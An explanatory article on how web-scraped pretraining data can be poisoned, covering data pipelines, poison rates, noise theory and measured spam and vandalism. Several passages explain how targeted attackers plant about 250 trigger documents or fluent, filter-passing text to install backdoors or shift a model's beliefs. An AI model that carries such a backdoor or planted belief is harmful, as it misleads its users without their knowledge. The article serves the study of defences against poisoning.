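# Mass low-skill contributions and targeted adversaries as threats to web-scraped training data

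## How web text becomes training data

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn by predicting the next piece of text in an enormous collection of documents. Most of those documents come from the public web, where almost anyone can write. Many vandals, spammers and practical jokers write there, mostly without thinking about language models. A much smaller number of people may write there to make a future model behave in a particular way. Researchers call text planted for that purpose *poison*. Developers throw away nearly everything they collect, so the harm either group can do depends partly on what happens to a web page between publication and training.

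### One page through the pipeline

Suppose a blog post compares two family cars and has thirty reader comments underneath. It enters the pipeline when a crawler, a program that follows links and saves a copy of each page it reaches, visits the blog. Some developers run their own crawlers. Anthropic (2026) says its crawlers collected material for Claude Opus 5 from March 2024 to July 2026. Many developers also take pages from Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation that publishes a new archive of web pages roughly every month. According to Common Crawl's *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026), its crawler saved 2.14 billion pages from 40.2 million hosts between 7 and 20 August, including 0.7 billion from addresses it had never visited before. Common Crawl's October archive is about the same size. Each archive is a sample of the web, so the car post may be in one month's archive and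 missing from the next.

Commercial developers publish summaries of what they do with such pages. OpenAI, for instance, lists Common Crawl text among the training data for GPT-5.5, and says the steps it applies to other public datasets include quality filtering, deduplication and safety filtering. The Allen Institute for AI disclosed much more about its Olmo 3 family of models, releasing the training data and the code. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that the team started from 104 Common Crawl archives and trained on about one web document in eighty.

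| Step in the Olmo 3 web pipeline | What the step removes | Documents left |
|---|---|---|
| Crawl and text extraction | Page code | 252.6 billion |
| Rule-based and language filters | Spam and adult sites, malformed or repetitive pages, text not in English | 38.8 billion |
| Exact deduplication | Identical copies | 12.8 billion |
| Near-duplicate removal | Copies with small differences | 9.8 billion |
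| Repeated-passage removal | Boilerplate inside otherwise different pages | 9.7 billion |
| Selection by topic and quality | Mostly low-scoring pages | 3.15 billion |

Extraction comes first because the crawler saves HTML, the code from which a browser draws a page. An extraction program keeps the main text of the car post and drops the rest. CuraWeb, another dataset built on Common Crawl, uses the same extraction tool as Olmo 3, and its paper (*CuraWeb*, 2026) lists headers, footers and advertisements as the discarded material. But Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) found in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* that reader comments usually count as part of the text and stay in.

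The next step applies simple rules that need little computation, even across billions of pages. Ettinger and colleagues checked each address against a blocklist of spam and adult sites. They then dropped documents that were too short or too long, contained too many symbols or too few letters, repeated themselves heavily, or used common spam phrases. Next, a small classifier estimates how likely each text is to be in English. Developers choose the cutoff. *CuraWeb* keeps anything above 0.5, while the English dataset FineWeb requires 0.65. About 40% of extracted Common Crawl documents pass FineWeb's test, according to *FineWeb2* (2025), which used the other 60% as raw material for a multilingual dataset. A page that fails a language filter may therefore still be good, and may well be used to train another model.

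Deduplication removes copies, which are common partly because the crawler keeps returning to the same sites. A model learns very little from training on the same text more than a handful of times. If the crawler saved the car post in March and again in June with no change, exact deduplication leaves one copy. If four new comments appeared in between, the two versions are near-duplicates, and the Olmo 3 pipeline keeps the more recent one. A last pass removes repeats of any passage of 500 bytes or more that recurs across documents. The order of steps differs between pipelines. *CuraWeb* removes exact copies, reducing 184.9 billion documents to 41.4 billion, before it applies its blocklist.

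A page of fluent, empty prose can pass all the rules above, and *FLUX* (2026), a study of how to build such datasets, concludes that removing such pages typically takes a trained model. A quality filter does this by scoring documents so that developers can discard the ones that look poor. Ettinger and colleagues trained theirs to distinguish a sample of ordinary web pages from a set of good examples, which included chatbot conversations and plain-language answers to readers' questions. A high score therefore means that a page resembles a helpful explanation, not that it is true. They then sorted the web documents into 24 topics and 20 quality tiers, and decided how much of each to use. They deliberately repeated some high-scoring pages, so a model can train on the same page several times.

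The chosen web pages made up about 76% of the Olmo 3 pretraining mix, and academic papers and computer code made up most of the rest. The mix contained 5.93 trillion *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words. In pretraining, the model predicts each token from those before it. After every batch of predictions, the training program adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make the tokens that actually came next a little more likely, whether the text is true or false.

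Post-training follows pretraining and is meant to turn a text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions and refuses harmful requests. It uses far less text, most of it chosen or generated for this purpose: worked examples of good answers, pairs of better and worse answers, and problems with solutions that a program can check. Post-training can weaken something the model picked up from the car post, but it cannot undo the fact that the model was pretrained on it.

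### Poison count and poison rate

Two easily confused measures describe how much of a training set is poisoned. The *poison count* is the number of poisoned documents in the training set. The *poison rate* is the share of the training set that is poisoned, measured in documents or tokens.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, planted 250 documents in training sets of several sizes. The documents averaged 1,680 tokens, which gives

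250 × 1,680 = 420,000 poisoned tokens.

Their largest model had 13 billion parameters, and they followed a common rule of thumb of about 20 training tokens per parameter, or 260 billion tokens in all. The poison rate by tokens was therefore

420,000 ÷ 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.0000016, or 0.00016%.

Their smallest model had 600 million parameters and was trained on about 12 billion tokens. The same 250 documents made up 0.0035% of those tokens, a rate more than twenty times higher.

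Earlier studies of pretraining typically assumed that an attacker controlled a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. In a training set of 260 billion tokens, that is 260 million tokens, or roughly 155,000 documents of the length that Souly and colleagues used. In the Olmo 3 mix, it would be about 3.5 million documents. Larger training sets therefore make the attacker's job harder if an attack needs a certain share of the data, but not if it needs a certain number of documents. In the second case, they may even help the attacker by drawing in more of the web.

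The poisoning rate can also differ depending on whether it is measured by document or by token. The comments that Graf and colleagues used to test the pipeline averaged 37.5 words. A long article with one such comment at the bottom counts as a poisoned document even though nearly all of its tokens are clean.

### What poison can do to a model

A *backdoor* is a hidden behaviour that appears only when a certain *trigger* is present in the input. The trigger can be a word, an odd string of characters or a situation. In one of Souly and colleagues' experiments, the model wrote ordinary English until the trigger appeared, then switched to German. Backdoors are hard to find because a developer who tests the model without knowing the trigger sees nothing wrong.

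*Belief manipulation* shifts what a model says about a subject for all users, without needing a trigger. Graf and colleagues planted text that favoured one company over a rival, such as Citroën over Renault, citing ordinary reasons like reliability, cost or comfort. To measure the effect, they took a sentence praising Citroën, swapped the two names, and compared the probabilities the model assigned to the two versions. A message like this could appear in a reader comment under the imaginary car post without looking out of place.

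Some damage is less specific, and researchers often measure it with *perplexity*, which says how badly a model predicts a text. For a text of N tokens, where the model gave probability pᵢ to the token that actually came in position i,

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ ).

If a model gives every correct token a probability of one in four, its perplexity is 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely options each time. Higher perplexity means worse predictions. If junk data has made a model worse at English, the model will have higher perplexity on clean English text. Perplexity can also be used to detect gibberish, because random tokens are nearly impossible to predict. Souly and colleagues used it this way to score a backdoor that made models produce nonsense. They compared the perplexity of text generated with and without the trigger, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful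 attack.

### Learning from a page and looking it up

A chatbot can repeat false claims from a web page it never trained on, because many chatbots now search the web when a user asks a question. This is called *retrieval*. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (Liu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual sequence. The system turns the question into search terms, fetches candidate pages, ranks them, and passes the best ones to the language model, which writes an answer with links. The page is part of the model's input for that one answer and doesn't change the model's parameters.

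AI-search platforms can retrieve and cite new web text quickly. Liu and colleagues published articles about a concept they had made up, and 8 of the 10 platforms they measured cited the articles within seven days. They also paid a marketing service $14 to post about an invented research topic, and one platform cited a post within an hour. Their study did not cover training-data poisoning, and none of these results required it.

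Training is slower, with months between the end of a model's training data and its release. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* page, that model's data ends in January 2026 and it was released on 9 June. For the next version, the *Claude Fable 5.1* page gives June and 1 September. Olmo 3 came out in late 2025, and its training data includes no Common Crawl pages from after December 2024. Crawling also adds delay, since a hoax posted on 21 August 2026 would have missed that month's Common Crawl archive by a day. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* notes that a model may not know about events after its cutoff. A chatbot that repeats yesterday's hoax has therefore almost certainly looked it up online.

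News coverage still often calls this poisoning. In June 2026, the search engine DuckDuckGo's chatbot falsely told users that Donald Trump had died of rabies. Tom's Guide's *DuckDuckGo's AI falsely claimed Donald Trump died of rabies* connected the answer to a joke on r/poisonai, a Reddit group with about 45,000 subscribers who post absurdities hoping to mislead AI systems, and treated the episode as data poisoning. But the chatbot cited Reddit and later stopped giving the answer. Both facts fit retrieval better than training, although neither is conclusive. A company can block an embarrassing answer by hand, and a link under an answer does not prove that the words came from the linked page. Liu and colleagues addressed the second problem by putting distinctive names, phrases and figures in their posts and looking for those exact details in the answers.

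The simplest way to test whether training was affected is to switch web search off and ask again. If the model still produces the claim, either the claim is in its parameters or the model generated it by chance. A distinctive detail makes chance much less likely. Comparing model versions also helps, since a model with a training cutoff before the text appeared should not produce the claim, while a later one might. Anyone can search Olmo 3's training data for the document itself, but outsiders cannot do this for a model whose developer keeps its training data private.

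The most direct evidence comes from experiments that train models on planted text. Graf and colleagues pretrained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on web text that contained known amounts of planted material, and the models' preferences moved clearly towards the company that the planted text favoured. The models used no search tool, so the planted text could only have influenced them through training. Experiments like this establish that planted text can change a model, but it is much harder to tell from outside whether it has changed any particular commercial chatbot.

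The two routes also differ in how long the damage lasts. A search system can drop a bad page as soon as someone notices it, whereas a developer who finds poison in a finished model may have to train a new one from scratch. Most of the defense therefore has to happen before pretraining, when filters check for spam phrases, repetition, copied text and poor prose. These are signs of people and bots writing carelessly and in bulk, and someone who plants a single claim in clear, original English leaves none of them.

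## What separates a mass contributor from a targeted adversary

A *mass contributor* is one of many people or bots adding low-quality or false text to the web, with little skill and no shared plan. A *targeted adversary* is a person or group that writes text to make a model trained on it behave in one chosen way. *Diffuse contamination* is the combined junk that mass contributors leave in a training set. *Targeted poisoning* means planting training documents that all teach the same chosen behaviour or claim.

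Each definition bundles several traits that usually go together but can come apart. Five of them are worth separating.

| Property | Typical mass contributor | Typical targeted adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Intent toward the model | None; writes for readers, search engines or fun | Wants one particular change in a model |
| Coordination | Acts without regard to the others | Works alone or in a group with a plan |
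| Knowledge of the training pipeline | None | Knows the usual steps and can try out public filters |
| Shared lesson | Documents teach unrelated things | Documents all teach the same thing |
| Adaptation to defences | Dodges moderators and spam filters, if anything | Rewrites text until it passes filters for training data |

Knowledge and adaptation come in degrees. Graf and colleagues assume an attacker who has no access to a developer's code, data or model and cannot tell which pages a crawler will save. But the attacker can download the filters that some developers publish and test a draft on them. Many spammers also rewrite their text to get past the filters of search engines and blog hosts, and text that gets past those may well get past a training filter too.

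Documents share a lesson if training on them pushes a model towards the same behaviour or claim, even if they share no wording. For each pair of rival companies, Graf and colleagues kept 20 of their texts out of training, and the models' preferences shifted on those too. Differently worded texts also get past deduplication.

### Skill and numbers

It is tempting to picture mass contributors as many and clumsy, and a targeted adversary as one clever person. But skill, here the ability to write text that survives the filters and teaches a model what the writer intends, is a separate matter from how many people take part. All four combinations are possible:

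- **Few people, little skill:** a schoolboy replaces a paragraph of an encyclopedia article with an insult.
- **Many people, little skill:** thousands of comment spammers advertise unrelated products.
- **Few people, much skill:** one attacker writes a few hundred fluent documents around a single trigger.
- **Many people, much skill:** a propaganda network pays professional writers to repeat one message.

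The number of people involved is also hard to judge from outside. One person can use commenting software to post under thousands of names, and a training set doesn't record who wrote each document.

### Random errors and aligned errors

A toy example shows why a shared lesson makes such a difference. Suppose a model has a single adjustable number, and each bad document raises or lowers it by one. If ten thousand people write one document each, and each document is equally likely to raise or lower the number, most of the changes cancel out.

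To find out how much is left over, square the total. The result contains each push multiplied by itself, which always gives 1, and each push multiplied by every other push, which averages zero if the pushes are independent. The squared total therefore averages 10,000, and the typical net push is

√10,000 = 100.

One hundred pushes to the right also add up to 100, so a hundred documents with a shared lesson move this model about as far as ten thousand without one. The author of the hundred also chooses the direction, while the crowd's net push is equally likely to go left or right.

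Much larger accidental totals are rare. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) sets out Hoeffding's inequality, which limits the chance that an average of independent quantities strays far from its expected value. Applied here, it shows that the chance of a net push of 300 or more in either direction is at most 2.2%, and the chance of 500 or more is below one in 100,000.

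A real model has billions of parameters instead of one, which further dilutes the crowd's effect. If the same 10,000 pushes are spread at random over 100 independent directions, each direction gets about 100 of them, and the typical net push is only 10. An attacker who wants to move the model in one direction can use every document to push it that way.

All of this assumes that the errors are independent and average zero. Spammers who all advertise the same product break the second condition, so their 10,000 pushes add up to 10,000. If 51% of the pushes go right and 49% go left, the expected net push is 200, twice the typical net push from random errors alone. With a million writers, the same bias produces an expected net push of 20,000, against random scatter of about 1,000. The net push from bias grows in proportion to the size of the crowd, while the scatter grows only with its square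 root, so a large enough crowd with a small common bias can outweigh a determined attacker.

Even when the claims in unrelated junk cancel out, its effects on style and quality can add up. Spam pages about unrelated products disagree about what to buy, but each one makes the model slightly more likely to predict spam.

### Formal models of corrupted data

Statisticians and computer scientists have studied bad data for decades. Much of their theory concerns classifiers, programs that learn from labelled examples to sort new ones into two classes, so it applies only loosely to text prediction. But it precisely defines what each kind of contributor can do.

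The mildest model is *random classification noise*, which Angluin and Laird introduced in *Learning From Noisy Examples* (1988). Every example starts with the correct label, which then flips with some probability η below one half, independently of the others. They illustrate this with a customs official who learns to recognise smugglers by searching travellers. Sometimes the search misses the contraband, or someone has hidden it in an innocent person's bag.

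Errors like these slow learning down but do not mislead it. As Diochnos shows, the rate at which a rule disagrees with the noisy labels is

η + (1 − 2η) × (the rule's true error rate).

With 20% noise, a perfect rule disagrees with 20% of the labels, and a rule that is wrong 10% of the time disagrees with 26%. The perfect rule still has the lower disagreement rate, so a learner with enough examples can find it. At noise rate η, the standard guarantee requires 1/(1 − 2η)² times as many examples, or 25 times as many at 40% noise.

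Angluin and Laird's noise model is the closest match to mass contributors who get facts wrong in unrelated ways, but the match is still poor in two respects. Angluin and Laird had in mind a reliable process that selects the examples and a separate, noisy one that labels them, whereas people on the web choose both their subjects and what to say about them. People also copy each other, so their errors are not independent. Diochnos describes a variant, class-conditional noise, in which mistakes can be more common in one direction than the other. This variant better describes spammers who all praise the same thing.

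*Malicious noise* is much harsher. An adversary may replace randomly selected examples, including their labels, with anything. *Learning Disjunction of Conjunctions* (Valiant, 1985) proved that some learning algorithms can tolerate a limited rate of errors, even when the adversary picks the worst ones.

Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, showed how little of this any learner can withstand. Suppose one question makes up 1% of all the examples, and two candidate rules give different answers to that question and agree on everything else. The adversary uses every turn to submit the question with the wrong answer. Once wrong answers are as common as right ones, the data look the same whichever rule is true, and no algorithm can tell them apart. If e is the error rate the learner must stay below, this happens at a noise rate of

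e / (1 + e),

or about 0.99% when e is 1%. In 10,000 examples, that means roughly 99 honest answers to the question and 99 false ones. Random flips would have to affect nearly half of all the labels before learning became impossible.

The adversary in this argument only has to match the number of honest examples on one subject, regardless of how many there are on others. This is the part of the model that best fits a targeted adversary on the web. If honest writers rarely mention the subject, that number is small, and for a made-up trigger phrase it may be zero.

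Kearns and Li's adversary fits poorly in other ways. It has unlimited computing power and knows both the correct rule and the learner's internal state. Kearns and Li wanted guarantees that hold for errors of any origin, including hardware faults, and were not describing a plausible person. Their adversary also wants the learner to fail overall, which someone planting a backdoor usually does not. If the trigger appears in one input in a million, a model that always misbehaves on it has an error rate of 0.0001% from the backdoor, which is too small for almost any test of average accuracy to detect.

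Diochnos distinguishes noise, where chance decides which examples the adversary may alter, from poisoning, where the adversary chooses which examples to alter, up to a limit. In his example, for one simple class of rules, an attacker makes a learner wrong on 10% of inputs by changing slightly more than 5% of the labels. The attacker picks a tenth of the possible inputs and flips just over half of the labels there. If chance had picked the examples and the attacker had controlled only their labels, correct labels would have remained in the majority everywhere, and with enough data the learner could have withstood a noise rate approaching 50%.

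*Huber's contamination model*, which dates from 1964, describes the whole data set at once. It assumes that the data come from the mixture

(1 − ε)P + εQ,

where P is the distribution of clean data, Q is any other distribution, and ε is the share of the data that comes from Q. In the case of training data, ε is the poison rate. The model covers both kinds of contributor, and what separates them is Q. Mass contributors produce a broad Q with thousands of unrelated topics and errors. A targeted adversary produces a narrow one.

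Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, apply this mixture to language models. If the model has settled at its best parameters for clean text and the loss (the measure of prediction error that training reduces) is smooth around that point, a small amount of poison changes the parameters by approximately

−ε × H⁻¹ × g.

Here g is the average gradient of the loss on the poisoned documents, which is their average push on the parameters with the sign reversed. H describes how steeply the loss on clean text rises as the parameters move away from their best values. g is large when the documents push in similar directions, but when the directions are unrelated, g is close to zero and the model hardly moves. The toy example showed the same effect with one parameter instead of billions.

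The formula predicts the direction of the change more reliably than its size. Under the same assumptions, the damage to the model's performance on clean text should grow with the square of the poison rate. In Halder and colleagues' own pretraining runs, it grew as a non-integer power of the poison rate, and the exponent varied with model size and training length. They propose that unusually heavy-tailed structure in the data or the loss is responsible.

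Backdoors are a more serious problem for any account based on the poison rate. With everything else fixed, the formula predicts that 250 documents should change Souly and colleagues' largest model far less than their smallest, yet roughly that number was enough at every size. A plausible explanation is that clean text without the trigger barely constrains how the model responds to the trigger. H is then close to zero in that direction and H⁻¹ is very large, so even a very small ε can produce a large change. The approximation is also least reliable in such directions.

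The remaining distinction is whether an adversary sees the data before corrupting it. *On the power of adaptivity in statistical adversaries* (Blanc, Lange et al., 2021) compares oblivious adversaries, who must commit to their corruption before the sample is drawn, with adaptive ones, who see the sample first. In Huber's model, an oblivious adversary adds bad data, while malicious noise lies somewhere between oblivious and adaptive. In this literature, "adaptive" means that the adversary sees the data, not that it rewrites text to get past a filter.

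Seeing the sample can give an adversary much more influence. Suppose a program collects a large number of coin tosses and outputs "yes" only if the number of heads is an exact multiple of 100. An adversary who can see the tosses can get either answer by changing at most 50 of them, while one who can only bias the coin in advance has hardly any influence on the answer.

Mass contributors are oblivious in every sense. Graf and colleagues' attacker is close to oblivious too, having to post before the crawl without knowing which pages will be included. Publishing training sets makes an attacker less oblivious, since they can study the last data set before writing for the next one. Even so, Blanc and Valiant (2024) conclude that hiding a data set adds little robustness. In *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent*, they prove that an algorithm that withstands an oblivious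 adversary can be made to withstand the corresponding adaptive one by collecting a larger sample and running on a random part of it.

The guarantee does not help much at the scale of the web. The required sample grows with the fourth power of the number of examples the algorithm uses, so an algorithm that needs a thousand examples would have to collect about a trillion, before counting other factors. Secrecy may still help a developer who cannot collect that many.

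The type of corruption also matters. In *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?*, Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2025) study "nasty" noise, where an adversary sees all the data and chooses which examples to overwrite. They proved, under a standard cryptographic assumption, that efficient algorithms for some learning problems can tolerate a far higher rate of malicious noise than of nasty noise. A wiki editor can overwrite honest text, but most people on the web can only add their own, so models of added data are usually more realistic.

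### Hard cases

When a vandal posts a false claim as a joke and thousands of people copy it, all of them are mass contributors, because the vandal has no interest in language models and the copiers have no plan. Their combined effect can still resemble targeted poisoning, since they may leave thousands of documents that teach the same false claim, and many of the retellings would survive deduplication.

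A spammer who has never heard of language models might praise one brand of vitamin pills on 10,000 pages. His intent and knowledge make him a mass contributor, but if his pages reach the training set, they push the model towards recommending the pills just as an attacker's would. His main obstacle is that his text probably looks like spam.

An attacker who hires a comment bot is a single targeted adversary with a high output. Thousands of accounts post the message, perhaps in clumsy prose, and to a moderator they would look like many separate contributors. Graf and colleagues compare this arrangement to a social botnet, in which one operator controls many accounts.

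Reddit users who post absurdities to fool chatbots intend to mislead AI, unlike spammers. But most of them make up their own jokes, so their posts have little in common beyond being false. They therefore belong with the mass contributors, at least until many of them start repeating the same joke.

In these cases, the best predictor of what a model would learn is whether the documents teach the same thing. Intent and coordination are poor predictors. Training uses only the text, not the reasons people wrote it, so a sincere recommendation, a paid one and a planted one have the same effect if the words are the same. Coordination can lead people to write documents that teach the same thing, but so can copying and a common commercial interest.

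Knowledge of the pipeline and adaptation to defences matter earlier, because they help determine how many documents get past the filters. Even a perfectly consistent message has no effect if none of it reaches the training set. Intent also matters indirectly, because it affects the choice of subject. A spammer has to write about products that people already search for, where honest reviews and rival spam counter the spammer's message. Someone trying to influence the model can choose a phrase that appears nowhere else on the web.

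## Vandalism, spam and pranks: how much there is and what it does to a model

How much junk from mass contributors stays online depends heavily on the site. Thousands of volunteers remove it from Wikipedia, but it stays on an abandoned blog because nobody maintains the page. Some researchers have measured the junk on a few sites, and others have trained models on known amounts of it. Their results together give a rough idea of the damage.

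### Vandalism on Wikipedia

Vandalism, spam and pranks are easiest to measure on Wikipedia, because it keeps a public record of nearly every change. Anyone can edit most of its pages without an account, and the edit goes live at once. According to *HelloFresh* (2024), a benchmark built partly from Wikipedia edits, people made around 7 million edits in January 2024, and editors reversed about 300,000 of them, or 4.3%.

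Those 300,000 edits include honest mistakes and changes that other editors disagreed with, as well as vandalism. In an edit war, where two sides keep undoing each other's work, about half of the reversed edits are good-faith attempts to remove vandalism, according to *Fair multilingual vandalism detection system for Wikipedia* (2023). Software has trouble identifying these, so that system's training data excludes edit wars. The 4.3% figure therefore probably overstates vandalism, although it also excludes any vandalism that nobody has noticed.

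Wikimedia uses a narrower definition in *What is the efficiency of Automoderator in countering vandalism on wikis*, a plan for evaluating a tool that automatically reverses bad edits. The plan counts an edit to an article as vandalism if a different editor reversed it within 12 hours, and if its author had made fewer than 15 edits and had started editing less than 48 hours before. This excludes most quarrels between regular editors, but it also excludes all vandalism that survives for more than 12 hours, so it can't show how long the worst cases last.

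*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) measured reversal times without such a cutoff. It identified reversals in English Wikipedia from January 2021 to June 2022 by searching for the stock phrases editors use when they undo something, then measured the time since the edit immediately before. About 35% of the reversals took more than 30 minutes. The true delays are probably longer, since the bad edit was sometimes further back in the page's history.

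Programs do much of the work of reversing vandalism on Wikipedia. The best known, ClueBot NG, has patrolled the English edition since 2010. It scores each new edit with a neural network and reverses those that look most like vandalism. Human patrollers watch the feed of recent changes, keep lists of pages to monitor and block repeat offenders.

ClueBot NG's operators have to balance catching vandalism against wrongly reversing good edits. In *Bots/Requests for approval/ClueBot NG/Trial 2* (2010), a Wikipedia discussion page, one of the bot's developers said it removed over 50% of vandalism at a false-positive rate of 0.25%. If 4,000 of every 100,000 edits were vandalism, the bot would remove at least 2,000 of them and wrongly reverse about 240 of the 96,000 good edits, so roughly one in nine of its reversals would be a mistake. A stricter setting would catch a larger share of the bad edits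 (higher recall), but it would also drive away more well-meaning newcomers. A developer filtering a copy of Wikipedia for training can be much stricter, because removing good edits from the copy doesn't drive newcomers away.

For a training set, what matters is how much vandalism is live when someone makes the copy. That number is the rate at which bad edits arrive multiplied by the average time they last. At 300,000 a month, about 400 arrive every hour. If they lasted an hour on average, a copy would contain about 400 of them, spread over millions of articles. But suppose that one in a hundred lasted a year. Those alone would add

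4 per hour × 8,760 hours ≈ 35,000.

A copy made at a random moment contains little fresh vandalism, unless someone has timed an edit to be captured in it. Most of the bad text in the copy is likely to be old.

Hoaxes are the best-studied example of bad text that stays online for a long time. *The role of online attention in the supply of disinformation in Wikipedia* (2023) cites a 2016 study by Kumar and colleagues, who found that editors caught 92% of known hoaxes within a day, while 1% survived for more than a year. The longer a hoax had survived, the more likely it was to keep surviving. These figures cover only hoaxes that somebody eventually exposed.

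The hoaxes that survive Wikipedia's patrols are well written. *Hoaxpedia* (2024) compares 311 hoax articles with real articles on similar subjects and finds that the hoaxes follow Wikipedia's guidelines and usual structure. On one measure of style, the median was 9.5 for hoaxes and 9.4 for real articles. In the editing histories of 164 of the hoaxes, most activity comes at the beginning, when patrollers check new pages, and at the end, when editors debate deletion. A quality filter would probably give such an article a good score. Few vandals take this much trouble, so Wikipedia's patrols remove most mass low-skill contributions and miss a small amount of more skilful work.

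### Spam in crawled text

The rest of the web has no comparable patrol. Search-engine spammers fill pages with popular search phrases so that their sites rank higher. It is hard to tell how much of a crawl is spam, because developers usually remove it along with other unwanted text. For example, the rule-based filters for Olmo 3 discarded about 85% of the extracted documents, but many of those were not in English.

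In *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) looked for traces of spam in models' vocabularies, the lists of tokens that models can read and write. Developers usually build a vocabulary with byte-pair encoding. This method splits a large sample of text into bytes, then repeatedly merges the most common pair of neighbouring pieces into a new token until the vocabulary is full. A long phrase can become a single token only if it was very common in the sample.

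The vocabulary of OpenAI's GPT-4o has more than 1,600 tokens of three or more Chinese characters. A panel of six experts classed 773 of them, or 46.6%, as polluted. The panel's definition was broad and included phrases like "watch online", but online gambling (27.7%) and adult content (13.2%) alone made up about 41% of all the tokens reviewed. OpenAI kept the same vocabulary for several later models, including GPT-5.

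Other developers' vocabularies are much cleaner. Zhang and colleagues trained a model to do the experts' job and used it to class 1% of the long Chinese tokens in Alibaba's Qwen models as polluted, 0.17% in DeepSeek-V3, and none in the older GPT-4. These developers could all draw on the same web, so the differences probably come from how they chose and cleaned their samples of it.

A direct count found that 2.14% of the Chinese text in mC4, a public multilingual dataset built from Common Crawl, was polluted. An estimate of this figure from a vocabulary alone, using the fact that more common tokens tend to come earlier in the list, gave 3.13%. Spam makes up a much larger share of the long Chinese tokens, nearly half, because most Chinese words have only one or two characters. The long tokens are therefore mainly fixed phrases, and spam consists largely of fixed phrases.

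They then applied the method to GPT-4o, whose training data is private. One of its tokens is the full name of a Japanese adult-film actress, and they estimated that pages related to her made up about 0.5% of the model's Chinese training text. To check, they mixed such pages into an open dataset at that rate and built a new vocabulary from it. Her name was at position 181,497, close to 185,946 in GPT-4o's vocabulary. Using the same method, they estimated that her name was about 2.6 times as common as a polite Chinese word for "hello".

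The match makes the estimate plausible for the text OpenAI used to build the vocabulary. It is weaker evidence about the text the model trained on, since OpenAI may have filtered out many of those pages before training.

Spam also appears on otherwise good pages. One Chinese news site in mC4 carried ordinary articles, but the top and bottom of the page were filled with gambling phrases, one of which appeared 67 times. A filter that scores whole documents must either discard the news or keep the spam.

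### Machine translation and a joke about glue

Well-meaning contributors cause some of the worst contamination. Volunteers on four African-language Wikipedias estimated that 40% to 60% of the articles were uncorrected machine translations, MIT Technology Review reported in September 2025. Kenneth Wehr, an administrator of the Greenlandic edition, found that people who didn't speak the language had written almost all of it. These are estimates rather than systematic counts, but they are far higher than any measured rate of vandalism on the English edition.

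Bad translation also does more harm in a small language. Fewer people can spot it, and Wikipedia may supply a large part of the online text in that language. A translation program trained on those articles can learn their mistakes, and another enthusiast may then use it to write more articles.

A joke can reach users through retrieval, without a model being trained on it. In May 2024, Google's AI Overviews, which puts a generated answer above the search results, suggested adding about an eighth of a cup of non-toxic glue to pizza sauce to make the cheese stick. People soon traced the advice to a joke that a Reddit user had posted eleven years earlier. Google's head of search, Liz Reid, explained that AI Overviews draws on search results and that discussion forums had supplied some of the bad advice.

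The comment's author was a typical mass contributor who wrote it years before chatbots like this existed. A single comment among billions of documents would have been very unlikely to teach a model to recommend putting glue on pizza. But a search system needs only one matching page, and few serious pages discuss the subject.

### How well models tolerate random noise

Early research on noisy data was reassuring. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (2017), Rolnick, Veit and colleagues trained image classifiers on data with far more wrong labels than right ones. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, they added 100 randomly labelled examples for every clean one, and the classifier still labelled more than 90% of test images correctly.

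This is possible because 100 random labels spread across ten digits give each digit about ten votes, including the correct one, and the clean example adds an eleventh vote for the correct digit. With enough data, a classifier can detect this 11-to-10 lead. Rolnick and colleagues found that the amount of data needed grows with the dilution, as Angluin and Laird's theory of random label errors had suggested three decades earlier.

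This result is now mostly of historical interest, because language models have a different task. A classifier only has to rank the right answer first, but a language model learns how likely each next token is, and junk in the training set changes those probabilities. Suppose 1% of the training tokens are gibberish and the model can't predict where they will appear. It will then assign 1% of its probability to gibberish at every position, which leaves each correct token with 99% of its original probability and raises perplexity on clean text by about 1%.

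A few words of context are usually enough for a model to distinguish English prose from random characters. This may be why Ru, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data*, found that random noise increased the model's prediction error by much less than the noise's share of the data. They argue that the same mathematics explains why one model can learn many languages. But they also found that prediction error doesn't fully determine how well a model does on practical tasks, so noise that barely raises the error may still harm performance on those tasks.

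In *Scaling Laws Revisited*, Subramanyam and Chen (2025) quantified this tolerance by adding a measure of data quality to scaling laws, which predict a model's error from its size and the amount of training data. They estimated the effect of quality by training translation and text-prediction models on data with different amounts of injected noise. Moderate corruption did little harm, and the useful amount of data fell less than proportionally as quality fell. With cleaner data, a smaller model could reach the same error.

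### A power law for junk in pretraining

Halder and colleagues asked more directly how fast a model's English gets worse as the junk increases. They pretrained models with 135 million to 1.3 billion parameters on ordinary web text, mixed in junk at various rates, and compared each model with a clean one of the same design that had trained on the same number of tokens. They used two kinds of junk. One was random characters, and the other was French translations of English documents, so that the text switched language. They tested every model on clean text and calculated

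Δ = (perplexity of the poisoned model ÷ perplexity of the clean model) − 1.

If the clean model has a perplexity of 20 and the poisoned one 21, Δ is 0.05, a rise of 5%. Over the range they tested, the results roughly followed a power law,

Δ ≈ C × ε^a,

where ε is the poison rate by tokens. The constant C sets the overall level of damage, and the exponent a determines how quickly the damage falls as developers remove junk. The smooth approximation described earlier predicts a = 2, but the fitted exponents were not whole numbers.

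To see where the 2 comes from, imagine a model with one parameter, θ. Its loss on clean text is lowest at θ = 0 and rises on both sides like a bowl, as (h/2)θ². Junk pushes the parameter with a force of εg, and the clean text pulls it back with a force of hθ. The parameter settles where the two balance, at a distance of εg/h from the best value. The loss on clean text has then risen by

(h/2) × (εg/h)² = ε²g²/(2h).

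The displacement is proportional to ε, but the loss curve is flat at its minimum, so the damage is proportional to ε². Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so for small changes Δ is almost equal to the rise in loss. Halder and colleagues prove the same result for any number of parameters.

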